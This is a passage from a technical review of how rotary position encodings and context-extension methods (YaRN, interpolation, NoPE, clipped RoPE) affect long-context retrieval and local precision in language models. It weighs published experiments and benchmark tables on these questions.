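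Newer architectures show the same pattern. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) compared encodings within one design, HiLS, and found that RoPE failed at 16K while NoPE degraded sharply by 32K. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) studied models that mix NoPE attention with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory. These models extended best to longer texts when the NoPE scores grew with the logarithm of length and the linear layers were limited to a sliding window.

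### Crowding makes position noise worse

Wang and colleagues scaled the attention scores of a RoPE model by factors from 0.8 to 1.4, but its attention began to spread at almost the same length each time. YaRN, which changes the rotation angles as well as the scale, kept perplexity low. A rotary head therefore has a problem that sharpening attention can't solve, and crowding may amplify it.

On Wu, Du and Peng's account, eight fast channels of amplitude 1 add roughly normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to a score. Softmax does not average this noise away, because a distractor whose score rises by two points gains much more weight than one whose score falls by two points loses. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the average distractor's share of the softmax total grows by a factor of

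e^(σ²/2).

At σ = 2, the factor is 7.4. If the right key leads by 10 points among 100,000 tokens, and its own score stays the same, its weight drops from 0.18 to 0.03. The noise reduces the weight as much as cutting the lead by two points would.

A longer text also makes it more likely that at least one distractor will outscore the right key. Suppose that position noise lifts one distractor in 100,000 above the right key, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 percent among 1,000 tokens, 63 percent among 100,000 and almost 100 percent among a million. The noise in each score stays the same, but the right key's score now has to exceed the highest of many more distractor scores.

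Sharpening can't undo such a reversal, because it multiplies the noise along with everything else. Once a distractor has the higher score, a larger factor widens its lead. Length-dependent scaling therefore works best in heads that already rank keys reliably.

Another remedy is to reduce the number of tokens that compete for attention. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models* examines designs that divide the text into chunks and let the model attend only to a few selected ones. The best combination was trained on 4,000-token texts and generalised to 32 million tokens on RULER and BABILong, a test of reasoning over scattered facts. The number of tokens in the final softmax stays small however long the text is. The model still has to choose among all the chunks, but it picks the top few by rank alone, so a chunk with a tiny lead is selected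 just as reliably as one with a large lead. A distractor that outranks the right chunk can still push it out.

### When the model can recite the evidence

Crowding should matter less when a model can already find and recite the right passage. Du, Tian and colleagues tested this case with four tasks: adding three of 50 listed numbers, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming. They put the evidence first, then filler, then the question.

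Under a causal mask, the evidence can't attend to the filler after it, so its keys and values are the same in the long and short versions. Any loss of accuracy must arise later, as the model processes the question and writes its answer. The table gives the accuracy without filler and the points lost when the researchers added 30,000 masked filler tokens.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Points lost | Mistral 7B, no filler | Points lost |
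|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 97.0 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 34.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 19.6 | 64.5 | 15.1 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | 21.1 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 50.0 | 34.8 | 7.9 |

These losses are better evidence against position encoding than against length, although the paper presents them as an effect of length alone. In the masked long version, the softmax included the same tokens as in the short version, so there was no dilution. Apart from rounding, only the rotation between the evidence and the later tokens had changed. A model without position encoding (NoPE) would perform the same calculation on both versions, so its accuracy could not fall.

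Crowding and distance each seem able to reduce accuracy on their own. When up to 30,000 unmasked spaces came before the evidence and the question came directly after it, accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral. The spaces could have taken attention from the evidence, or altered its vectors, since the evidence could now attend to them.

Stronger models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o added numbers perfectly and lost 7 points on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the same mathematics problems. Weaker models did better when they first copied out the relevant evidence, then answered from a new prompt that contained only the copy and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. The new prompt removes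 both the crowding and the distance, so the gain doesn't show which mattered more.

### Why the middle is weak

The causal mask favours early tokens because information from them can travel along more paths. Take three tokens and let each attend equally to itself and everything before it. After one layer, the third token's vector contains a third of each. In the second layer, it averages three vectors that are already mixtures. The first consists entirely of token 1, the second is half token 1, and the third is one-third token 1. The share of token 1 is now

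(1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.61,

while token 2 has 0.28 and token 3 only 0.11. A third layer raises the share of token 1 to 0.79.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a stack of attention layers with bounded weights, every token's context converges on the first token as layers accumulate. A sliding window slows the convergence but doesn't stop it. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens pull the other way. With an ALiBi slope of m and roughly t layers, the most influential distance is about

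t/(e^m − 1).

For a slope of 1/16, this is about 60 tokens with four layers and 500 with 32 layers. A deeper model can therefore use text much further back than the penalty in any one layer suggests. RoPE's pull towards recent tokens is weaker than ALiBi's in this analysis, which covers only a slow channel.

Neither force explains the strong influence of the very end of the text. That requires residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so that a token's own vector reaches the top without passing through attention. Chowdhury derived the influence of each position in an untrained network with both a mask and residual connections. The part due to the mask alone, for H layers and a token at a fraction x of the way through the text, is

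(ln(1/x))^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!.

With four layers, a token 1 percent of the way into the input has about 290 times the influence of one halfway through. Residual connections add a spike in influence at the final token, and tokens in the middle have neither advantage. Chowdhury measured almost the same curve with and without RoPE in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network. This is expected because rotating random queries and keys leaves them just as random.

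However, the spike covers only the last token, and the last passage in Liu and colleagues' test was many tokens long. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) come closer to trained models by measuring how much each layer relies on attention and how much on the residual path. They predicted the influence of every position in ten models and compared it with the measured influence. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average error was equivalent to moving all the influence by 9 percent of the text's length, compared with 62 percent for a theory without residual connections. For ALiBi models, the attention part of the prediction used only the mask and the slopes, not the text's content.

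These results concern influence, mostly on texts of 256 tokens, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave its link to retrieval for later work. Training can also change the pattern. In Wu and colleagues' small networks, the U shape in retrieval appeared when the training answers came from the first and last positions, but not when they came from all positions equally. The attention sink doesn't seem to determine the bias either, since Rizwan and colleagues found that the two varied independently in four tiny models. The causal mask explanation also doesn't fit An and colleagues' tests of 13 open models, which did worst on information in the first third of the text.

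## Does stretching positions extend reach, and what does it cost nearby?

These explanations first make clearly different predictions about rescaling. If unseen angles cause the failure, slowing the channels should be enough, because every angle in the longer text then falls within the range covered in training. If training contains too few long-distance links, rescaling should achieve little until the model also trains on long texts. If crowding causes the failure, most of the benefit should come from the sharper scores that YaRN adds, not from the new angles. If rotation itself is the limit, slower channels should favor the right key over longer distances but respond less to one-token shifts. If positions should be fine nearby and coarse far away, stretching should work as long as it leaves the positions of the nearest tokens unchanged.

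Remapping frequencies gives very different results with and without fine-tuning. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) is more optimistic, stating that suitable remapping lets a model handle much longer texts "during fine-tuning or inference".

### YaRN compared with cutting off the text

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) compares YaRN without further training to simply cutting off the beginning of a long text until the rest fits the training length. Cropping keeps perplexity low because most tokens depend on recent text, but the model can't find anything in the missing part. With YaRN, on texts up to twice the training length, perplexity also stayed flat and the model also missed needles far from the question.

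They also tested SmolLM, a model with 362 million parameters, on texts longer than its training length of 2,048 tokens. The needle was a seven-digit number in a collection of essays, and each score is an average over all depths. The first row of the table shows 1/s, the share of needles a model would find if it found every one that survives cropping.

| Method, no training on long texts | 2 × training length | 4 × | 8 × |
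|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, with perfect retrieval from the rest | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| YaRN | 48.25 | 25.62 | 12.18 |
| LongRoPE2, a later rescaling method | 44.20 | 26.20 | 16.45 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 29.84 | 14.37 | 7.19 |

YaRN's scores were within two points of perfect cropping at every length. The decline was gentler on questions about real documents, perhaps because some answers lay near the end or needed only part of the document. On one question-answering task, SmolLM with YaRN scored 34.0 for texts of up to 4,000 tokens and 20.1 for texts of 8,000 to 16,000.

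Wertheimer and colleagues' results don't fit the cropping pattern. With untrained YaRN, their three-billion-parameter model lost less than four points on RULER between its training length and 16,000 tokens, where cropping would have removed three-quarters of the text. SmolLM is much smaller than that model and has a rotary base of 10,000 instead of 500,000. The base alone can't explain the difference, because a half-billion-parameter model that Gelberg and colleagues trained with a base of a million also did badly with YaRN. At twice its training length of 1,024 tokens, it found the right one of four needles in only 0.5 percent of trials.

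### Why slow channels must slow down by at least s

Gelberg and colleagues argue that this failure is inevitable for any method that rescales frequencies after training. Take a channel that turns less than once over the training length L, so that its largest familiar angle is ωL. In a text of length sL, a new frequency ω′ produces angles up to ω′sL. These stay in range only if

ω′ ≤ ω/s.

So every slow channel has to slow down by at least a factor of s. Its angle at distance r then falls from ωr to ωr/s or less, a change of at least

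ωr(1 − 1/s),

which grows with distance. In Llama 2's channel 48, which turns 0.001 radian per token, doubling the context changes the angle by 0.05 radian at 100 tokens and by a full radian at 2,000. At the larger distance, the cosine that multiplies the content term goes from −0.42 to 0.54.

The argument then relies on an earlier finding by Barbero and colleagues that heads use slow channels mainly to match content and fast channels mainly to attend by position. Other researchers dispute this interpretation. Gelberg and colleagues examined one head of each kind in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with YaRN set to double the context. The positional head's average attention hardly changed, but in the content-matching head, the last token's attention shifted substantially among the tokens around the needle.

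The algebra is correct, but the share of a head that rescaling affects depends on the training length and the base. Gelberg and colleagues write that a head with 64 coordinates and a base of 10,000 has at least five slow channels even at a training length of 32,000, but the formula gives only two of its 32 channels. At SmolLM's training length the formula gives eleven, so rescaling disturbs about a third of each head. Raising the base to a million would increase the number at 32,000 tokens to twelve.

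It is also less clear that the shift must do harm. For a key at distance r, a channel slowed by s turns as it normally would at r/s, where a match usually adds more to the attention score. An and colleagues' STRING also gives distant keys smaller distances, and it raised RULER scores without any training. The trouble with YaRN may be that its fast channels turn as they would at distance r and its slow channels as they would at r/s, a combination that never occurred in training.

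### What a billion tokens of training change

In *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied many extension methods to Llama 2 7B. Most of the versions they trained used the same billion-token sample, in sequences of up to 32K tokens. The table gives average RULER scores. The original model scored 80.9 at 4K.

| Method | Longest training text | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
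|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tokens and a recent window only | 4K | 81.1 | 30.0 | 18.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| NTK-aware, untrained | 4K | 81.1 | 44.5 | 14.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Self-Extend, untrained | 4K | 65.0 | 50.7 | 44.0 | 29.5 | 9.3 |
| Position interpolation | 32K | 84.6 | 76.0 | 69.6 | 57.7 | 0.0 |
| YaRN | 32K | 79.1 | 65.6 | 54.2 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| NTK-aware | 32K | 86.6 | 77.8 | 70.0 | 59.4 | 46.3 |

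Han and colleagues' method, in the first row, hides the middle of the text, so it serves as a cropping control. NTK-aware scaling without further training beat it at 8K but fell below it from 16K on. Self-Extend clearly beat it up to 32K. A model can therefore reach past its training length without further training if it reuses familiar distances in a suitable way, although Self-Extend lost 16 points at 4K.

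Training made a far larger difference: with it, NTK-aware scaling rose from 0.7 to 59.4 at 32K. Lu and colleagues also searched for better scale factors when they trained this method, so training may not account for the whole gain. They kept the original factors for YaRN and interpolation, which makes the comparison with those methods slightly uneven. Even the best version lost 27 points between 4K and 32K.

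The gain could come from seeing long texts or from more practice with the new frequencies. To separate these explanations, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with NTK-aware scaling on texts of either 4K or 32K tokens, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The 32K texts greatly improved needle retrieval, while the 4K texts barely changed it. The model had tended to miss needles where its attention was most spread out, and only the longer texts reduced that spread. Long texts contain more pairs of distant tokens and more tokens competing for attention, so the result supports the training view and the crowding view about equally.

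Training on long texts without rescaling positions barely extended LLaMA's context window in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Rescaling seems to make even a little long-text training effective.

Recent developers combine a larger base with interpolation. SK Telecom raised A.X K2's base from 10,000 to a million when it began training on 32K sequences and kept it there for the 128K stage. It found that this gave better retrieval than interpolation alone. To reach 256K, it only increased YaRN's scaling factor when running the model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* reports that the model then found the needle at every depth, including the half of the positions that cropping to 128K would have removed.

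This is a clear counterexample to the claim that untrained stretching can't extend reach, at the same factor of two that Gelberg and colleagues tested. But A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters and trained on about 360 billion tokens in its long-context stages. It also limits crowding, since each query attends to only 2,048 tokens selected by a small indexer. That may be why it works without YaRN's temperature, which SK Telecom left out. A single needle is also an easy test, so the result establishes reach under good conditions but is little evidence about fine order at 256K.

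### Wider field, coarser resolution

Position interpolation increases both the width of every channel's field and the smallest distance it can register by a factor of s. At s = 8, Llama 2's channel 16 can put about 251 tokens in order instead of 31, but the positional contrast doesn't reach 0.1 until a key is 36 tokens away, up from 4.5.

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie work out when this costs nothing. Suppose that in a text s times longer, every relevant distance is also s times longer, so that the dependency profile keeps its shape and only stretches. They call such data self-similar. A link at distance r moves to sr, where the slowed channel has the angle

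(ω/s) · (sr) = ωr.

The angle is the same as before, so every term in the channel's average contrast is unchanged and the channel is just as useful. The best frequency also falls from π/W to π/(sW), and interpolation lowers the channel's frequency by the same factor, s.

They illustrate the condition with a small network that learned to look up labels. In training, it read eight item-label pairs followed by a query, and the answer was always the label of the fifth pair. The network could have learned either "go to the middle" or "go back eight tokens", since both lead to the same pair. When given sixteen pairs without interpolation, it still went back eight tokens. With interpolation at s = 2, it went back about sixteen, to the middle of the longer list. Interpolation therefore gives the right answer if the task is to find the middle, but not if it is to go back a fixed number of tokens.

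### Does language stretch?

To find out which case natural language resembles, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one token tells you about another, at each distance in a large collection of training text. Because they couldn't stretch the text itself, they varied the tokenizer's vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary divides the same passage into fewer, longer tokens, which shortens every distance measured in tokens. The curves for different vocabulary sizes had similar shapes, falling quickly at first and then staying above zero over long distances.

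This supports approximate self-similarity, but only for the stretching that comes from changing the vocabulary, which measures the same documents in different units. A developer extending a context window needs to know how long documents differ from short ones, which this doesn't test. A verb in a novel is no further from its subject than a verb in a letter, so the short end of the profile doesn't change as the long end grows. Interpolation suits the long end, but methods that leave the fastest channels unchanged, such as YaRN, suit language better as a whole.

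The same researchers tested Llama 2 on strings of arithmetic problems. A longer string contains more problems, but each problem is as short as before. They applied interpolation without fine-tuning and measured perplexity in successive parts of the text.

| Positions | First 2,048 tokens | 2,048 to 4,096 | 4,096 to 8,192 | 8,192 to 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.09 | 2.05 | over 100 | over 100 |
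| Interpolation, s = 2 | 5.26 | 4.70 | 4.39 | not tested |
| Interpolation, s = 4 | 18.37 | 16.54 | 15.80 | 15.38 |

The first column directly measures the harm to local precision. The unaltered model already handled those tokens well, and none of them required a long reach, but slowing the channels by a factor of four made perplexity almost nine times as high. Accuracy also fell across the whole range.

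Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie contrast this drop in arithmetic performance with the low perplexity that Chen and colleagues obtained on books after interpolation. The comparison exaggerates the difference because Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned their model. Before fine-tuning, interpolation also hurt performance on prose, though much less than on arithmetic.

### How much of the local cost survives training

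Stretching positions made ordinary prediction only slightly worse in Lu and colleagues' trained models. On books cut to 2,048 tokens, the original Llama 2 had a perplexity of 6.61, compared with 6.88 after interpolation, 6.70 after YaRN and 6.63 after NTK-aware scaling. We would expect this order from the geometry, since interpolation slows the fastest channels and the other two methods don't. Zhong and colleagues also found that, at 2,048 tokens, interpolation changed the average attention pattern more than 20 times as much as YaRN or NTK-aware scaling did.

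The loss on code completion looks more serious. On a task with inputs averaging only about 1,000 tokens, Llama 2 scored 68.2 before extension. After training, it scored 55.1 with interpolation, 54.1 with YaRN and 56.8 with NTK-aware scaling. It scored 68.5 with Self-Extend, which needs no training and keeps nearby positions exact.

Most of the loss probably comes from the extra training, perhaps because its mixture of texts didn't suit the task, and a smaller part from the rescaling. Code depends on exact local order, so coarser positions could hurt it. But if they were the main cause, interpolation should have lost much more than the methods that leave the fastest channels alone, and it didn't. Landmark Attention, which retrieves chunks of text instead of rescaling positions, fell to 56.7 after its own training, while untrained NTK-aware scaling scored 63.6.

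### RoPE Profiler

If different tasks need different amounts of local precision, no single rescaling will suit them all. Wu, Du and Peng tested this idea in September 2026 with a tool called RoPE Profiler. It takes the queries and keys a model computed during an ordinary benchmark run, holds them fixed, and calculates what their scores would be at other distances. It then measures how much a one-token shift changes the score on average, and the predicted chance that a change of distance reverses two keys' ranking by score.

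The analysis covered Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in 49 task settings from nine benchmark sources. The measures of semantic reversal and positional insensitivity have different scales, so the analysis compared each setting's rank on one with its rank on the other. Reasoning tasks mostly ranked higher for semantic reversal, and retrieval among several keys mostly ranked higher for positional insensitivity. The two models' rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66. The ranks are relative to the other settings, so a task can rank high for reversal even if reversals seldom affect its answers.

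Tasks that ask for the item next to a target should be the clearest cases of positional insensitivity. In Llama, they ranked 34 to 38, in the lower part of the list, but in Qwen they were among the top three for semantic reversal. The two models may solve these tasks differently, since a model that records local order as it reads needs content matching more than fine positions to answer the question.

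Wu, Du and Peng then adjusted the heads that mattered most for each task, without retraining. They weakened the fast channels or stopped them from rotating in the half of the settings more prone to reversal, and strengthened these channels in the other half. Accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen and 25 in Llama.

Those figures are for the best of several adjustments, all tried on the same examples used for the final score, and the paper describes the search as exploratory. Accuracy improved in 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen and 32 for Llama, or about 65 percent. Luck could explain that rate, since at least one of two useless adjustments, each with an independent even chance of beating the original score, would beat it 75 percent of the time. The largest gains are harder to attribute to luck, but they need to be tested again on new examples, with the opposite adjustment as a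 control. If strengthening the fast channels helped reasoning tasks as much as weakening them did, the diagnosis would have contributed nothing to the gains.

### An experiment that could settle the question

No study so far has varied rescaling, training and crowding separately in one model. A researcher could start with a model trained on 4,096 tokens and make four copies, one for each combination of original or rescaled frequencies and further training on short or long sequences. All four would train on the same documents and number of tokens. The researcher would then run needle tests on each copy at every depth, with cropped text as a control, and use code completion and arithmetic on short inputs to measure any loss of local precision.

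To separate the effect of rotation from that of crowding, the researcher could double the distances without adding text. With s = 2, a 4,000-token text can have a gap of 4,000 in its position numbers between the needle and the question, and every angle stays within the trained range. Suppose the copy that was rescaled but not trained further misses the needle across this gap. If the copy trained on long texts still finds it, the gap itself does no harm, and the new rotations caused the failure. If the copy without further training finds the needle across the gap but misses it in a real text of 8,000 tokens, the extra tokens caused the failure.

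## Do slow channels carry meaning or distance?

Gelberg and colleagues' argument against rescaling relies on the assumption that heads use slow channels to match content. If they do, rotating those channels interferes with the matching, and a model should do as well or better without the rotation. But if heads use slow channels to estimate roughly how far away a token is, stopping the rotation should reduce the model's reach.

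A slow channel can do either job, depending on its phase. Its contribution to the score is A cos(ωr + φ), and while the angle ωr is small, this is close to

A cos φ − A ωr sin φ.

The first term, A cos φ, depends only on the content of the two tokens, and the second grows with distance. When φ = 0, the channel is almost purely a content match, and it still contributes 98 percent of A after turning 0.2 radians. When φ is minus a quarter turn, the channel contributes nothing at distance zero, and its contribution rises steadily as the key moves away. Stopping the rotation keeps A cos φ and removes everything that depends on distance.

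### Heads that attend by position

The content view comes mainly from Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*. They studied Google's Gemma 7B, which has 128 channels per head and a RoPE base of 10,000. They measured how much the model relies on each channel by the lengths of that channel's query and key arrows, which set its amplitude. In every layer, the slow channels had the longest arrows on average. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern.

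A few heads instead relied on the fastest channels and attended by position alone. One in the last layer attended to the current token, and one in the first layer attended to the previous token.

Barbero and colleagues show how RoPE makes a previous-token head possible. Give every token the same query, and give every token the same key, which is the query turned forward by ω. The score in one channel is then

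A cos(ω(r − 1)),

which is highest at r = 1. As A grows, the previous token's share of attention approaches 1 for any fixed text length.

With the fastest channel alone, the key 44 places further back scores 0.99984 times as much as the right one, so a lead of 10 points would require an amplitude of nearly 64,000. But Gemma's second channel turns 0.93 radian per token, so at that distance it is almost half a turn out of alignment. With both channels, an amplitude of about 5 in each is enough for the same lead. The queries and keys in Gemma's positional heads closely resemble this construction.

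A single head without rotation can't do the same in the first layer. If a text contains the same token twice in a row, the two copies have identical keys, so neither can get more than half of the attention.

### Un-rotated channels from the start

Barbero and colleagues suspect that Gemma's slow channels carry meaning, because moving a token hardly changes what these channels contribute to its attention score. In one head, a token that follows an apostrophe attends to the apostrophe, and every other token attends to the start of the text. The head uses fast channels to check the previous position, and Barbero and colleagues think it uses a slow channel to attend to the first token when there is no apostrophe there.

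This evidence comes from ten Shakespeare quotations, and according to Oka et al., the text examined was only 20 tokens long. A slow channel barely rotates across 20 tokens whatever its purpose, so the measurement can't show whether Gemma uses such channels to register distance in long texts.

Barbero and colleagues also prove that a head with a single rotary channel can't keep nearly all its attention on the right content in arbitrarily long texts, because the rotation eventually causes semantic reversals. Their remedy, p-RoPE, rotates only the fastest fraction p of the channels, so p = 1 is ordinary RoPE and p = 0 is NoPE. They trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch on 8,192-token texts and got the following perplexities.

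| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Slowest quarter un-rotated | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter un-rotated | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Slowest three-quarters un-rotated | 4.530 | 6.511 |

The slowest quarter includes all 28 channels that would not complete a turn over the training length. Ordinary prediction at 8,192 tokens evidently doesn't need their rotation. The table is much weaker evidence that the rotation does harm, since removing it improved perplexity by only 0.5 percent on Wikipedia and 0.01 percent on FlanV2. Removing the rotation from the fastest quarter also improved perplexity slightly on Wikipedia. Barbero and colleagues did not have the resources to test longer contexts.

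A copying test gives clearer support for the content view. *HoPE* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2024) trained 125-million-parameter models on 512-token texts and removed the rotation from every channel that would turn less than once over that length. The models then read a list of short sequences, followed by the start of one from the middle of the list, and had to complete it. Ordinary RoPE averaged 23.8 and HoPE averaged 60.2 across inputs within and beyond the training length. A version that replaced the slow channels with fast ones scored only 17.5.

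The models needed some channels that still match when the distance changes, and un-rotated channels did this better than slow ones. However, the task doesn't require knowing how far back the sequence was, so it can't show whether un-rotating channels removes the model's information about coarse order.

### Stopping the rotation after training

Oka et al. stopped the slowest channels from rotating in trained models, without retraining them, and measured perplexity on 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia. They also identified each model's dominant channel, the one whose arrows are most often the longest, averaged over heads and layers.

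| Model | Dominant channel | Unaltered | Slowest 10% un-rotated | Slowest 25% | Slowest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 117 of 128 | 2.52 | 2.70 | 81.66 | over 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54 of 64 | 2.54 | 2.58 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43 of 64 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 84.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51 of 64 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 7.46 |
| Phi-3 Small | 37 of 64 | 2.84 | 46.11 | 46.36 | over 100 |

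They conclude that models make little use of the rotation in channels slower than the dominant one. But for Llama 3 and Qwen3, the test was almost certain to produce this result. Over 4,096 tokens, the slowest quarter of the channels turns by at most 0.22 radian in Llama 3 and 0.13 in Qwen3, so stopping that rotation changes the scores very little. Both models trained on longer texts, where these channels turn further.

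Llama 2 is more informative. Its seven slowest channels turn by up to 1.1 radians over the text, yet removing their rotation raised perplexity by less than 2 percent. Removing the rotation from the slowest sixteen, which include the dominant channel and turn by up to 4.1 radians, ruined the model. But the other weights had adapted to that rotation, so this result doesn't show that a model trained without it would do badly.

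Phi-3 is the exception, as stopping its seven slowest channels multiplies its perplexity by sixteen. Oka and colleagues attribute this to Phi-3's sparse attention, which skips many pairs of tokens, but a fault in how the software applied the change seems more likely. Those channels turn less than 0.02 radian over the whole text, so stopping them should not have such a large effect unless their amplitudes are enormous.

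### What a larger base adds

Raising the base mostly gives a model more channels that behave as if they didn't rotate. Oka and colleagues trained small models on 512-token texts with several bases. At a base of 500,000, removing rotation from the slower half of the channels left perplexity at 19.35. At a base of 512, where even the slowest channel turns about one radian over the full text, removing rotation from only the slowest quarter raised perplexity from 19.58 to 24.28.

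Using a base of 500,000 instead of 512 helped slightly within the training length and hurt beyond it. At 512 tokens, perplexity was 19.35 with the larger base and 19.58 with the smaller one. At 1,512 tokens, it was 40.39 with the larger base and 21.19 with the smaller one.

The same trade-off was less clear in a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained on 1,024-token texts. A base of 1,024 gave slightly lower perplexity than a base of 10,000 at 2,048 tokens (42.4 against 46.6), but higher perplexity at 4,096 tokens. Neither version could retrieve a needle beyond the training length. When Oka and colleagues raised the base of the version trained with 1,024 to 8,192 at test time, it found most needles up to about 4,000 tokens. They did not try this rescaling on the version trained with a base of 10,000, so the test doesn't show that a small training base was responsible.

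### Clipped RoPE at 256K

*CoPE* tests changes to slow channels at much greater lengths. It uses clipped RoPE, which alters the 20 slowest of Llama 3 8B's 64 channels. Hard clipping sets their frequencies to zero, as p-RoPE does, and soft clipping multiplies them by a factor that falls smoothly from one to zero. Three versions of the model, including one with ordinary RoPE, were trained on 20 billion tokens in sequences of 64K with a base of 10 million, then on a billion tokens of instruction data. All three used YaRN beyond 64K. The table gives their scores on the HELMET benchmark.

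| Version | Average, 8K | 64K | 128K | 256K | Recall only, 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 55.7 | 52.9 | 44.3 | 14.4 | 71.4 | 26.1 |
| Hard clipping | 54.8 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 18.2 | 82.1 | 36.9 |
| Soft clipping | 58.1 | 58.7 | 52.7 | 28.5 | 76.0 | 34.0 |

The average at 256K covers only summarisation, question answering and recall. On recall, both kinds of clipping beat RoPE past the training length, and hard clipping did best. A model can therefore find facts at these distances without rotating its slowest channels. Hard clipping lowered the average score at 64K by two points, so the rotation may have been useful there, but each version had only one training run.

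*CoPE* attributes the weakness of hard clipping to ringing, the spurious waves that appear when a filter cuts a band of frequencies sharply out of a signal. The theorem behind this claim doesn't explain the results, because it applies to removing the slow channels' contributions from the score. Hard clipping stops those channels from turning but keeps their contributions as constants.

Much of soft clipping's lead comes from summarisation. At 64K tokens, it scored 30.9 on that task, compared with 11.1 for RoPE and 6.9 for hard clipping, while all three scored above 94 on recall. Even unclipped, none of the 20 channels turns more than about one radian over 64K tokens. Such small differences in rotation seem unlikely to triple a summarisation score, so this result needs replicating.

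### What happens when slow channels are deleted

Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, studied the heads that copy a needed token from far back in the text. In OLMo-2 7B, switching off all 87 of these heads cut needle recall from 1.00 to 0, while switching off 87 other heads had no effect.

Bayram then zeroed only some coordinates in the 30 strongest of these heads, using texts of 4,096 tokens. Zeroing the 32 slowest of the 128 coordinates reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.18, while zeroing 32 random ones reduced it only to 0.98. Zeroing the slowest 16 lowered recall to 0.885, and zeroing the fastest 16 didn't lower it at all. Zeroing the same slow coordinates in other heads of the same layers did no harm either. Zeroing slow coordinates also reduced recall in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, by an amount that depended on how many of the retrieval heads Bayram altered.

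Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, had reported a similar contrast. They reasoned that a fast channel helps little with retrieval when the target's distance varies, because no query can make the channel's contribution reliably positive. In a small experiment, they trained queries and keys to match at varying positions. Training with RoPE shrank the fast coordinates, and removing them made little difference. Neither result appeared without RoPE.

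They then masked coordinates in the retrieval heads of three models answering questions from 20 documents. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the fastest 32 coordinates lowered average accuracy only from 54.1 to 53.4 percent, but masking the slowest 32 lowered it to 15.2 percent. Masking the slowest 32 lowered accuracy from 60.5 to 4.1 percent when the answer was in the first document, but only from 48.6 to 36.2 percent when it was in the last, next to the question.

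Bayram concludes that slow channels carry long-range position. But zeroing a channel removes its whole contribution, A cos(ωr + φ), including the content match, while un-rotating it leaves the match, A cos φ. The two operations can therefore have opposite effects on a channel that carries only content, because zeroing destroys the match and un-rotating protects it.

The rotation angles suggest that these models lost content. OLMo-2 has a base of 500,000, so its 32 slowest coordinates, which form 16 channels, turn at most 0.22 radian over 4,096 tokens. Distance can therefore change each channel's contribution by at most 22% of its amplitude. When Bayram zeroed only the 16 slowest coordinates in Qwen2.5-7B, recall fell to 0.31. Those eight channels turn at most 0.023 radian over the text, so they are almost useless for distinguishing near tokens from distant ones. Llama 3 has the same base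 and head size as OLMo-2, and when Oka and colleagues removed the rotation from the same 16 channels at the same length, its perplexity did not change.

Two other patterns are consistent with distance but could also have other explanations. Recall in Qwen fell slightly further at 8,192 tokens (to 0.22) than in the matching run at 4,096 (to 0.28), but a longer text also has more competing tokens, so a weakened content match would do more damage. Llama may have lost less accuracy on the last document because other heads, which Chiang and Yogatama left intact, could still attend to it. This second pattern also didn't appear in Qwen2.5, where masking the slowest 16 coordinates cut accuracy to about 20 percent wherever the answer was.

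Work by Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), summarised in the LessWrong post *Massive Activations in DroPE*, also suggests that slow channels carry meaning. They found unusually large values in the slow coordinates of queries and keys. Models needed these values to use information in the text, as in passkey retrieval, but not to recall facts learned in training.

### A signal that varies slowly

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie object that a channel can be insensitive to small changes in position and still carry positional information. They also point out that training length affects which channels a model uses, and a fixed division between meaning and position wouldn't explain that effect.

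Both views predict a shift towards slower channels as training texts get longer, so that last point is weaker than it looks. A head that matches content needs channels that stay steady over the longer text, while a head that measures distance needs channels that cover a wider range of distances.

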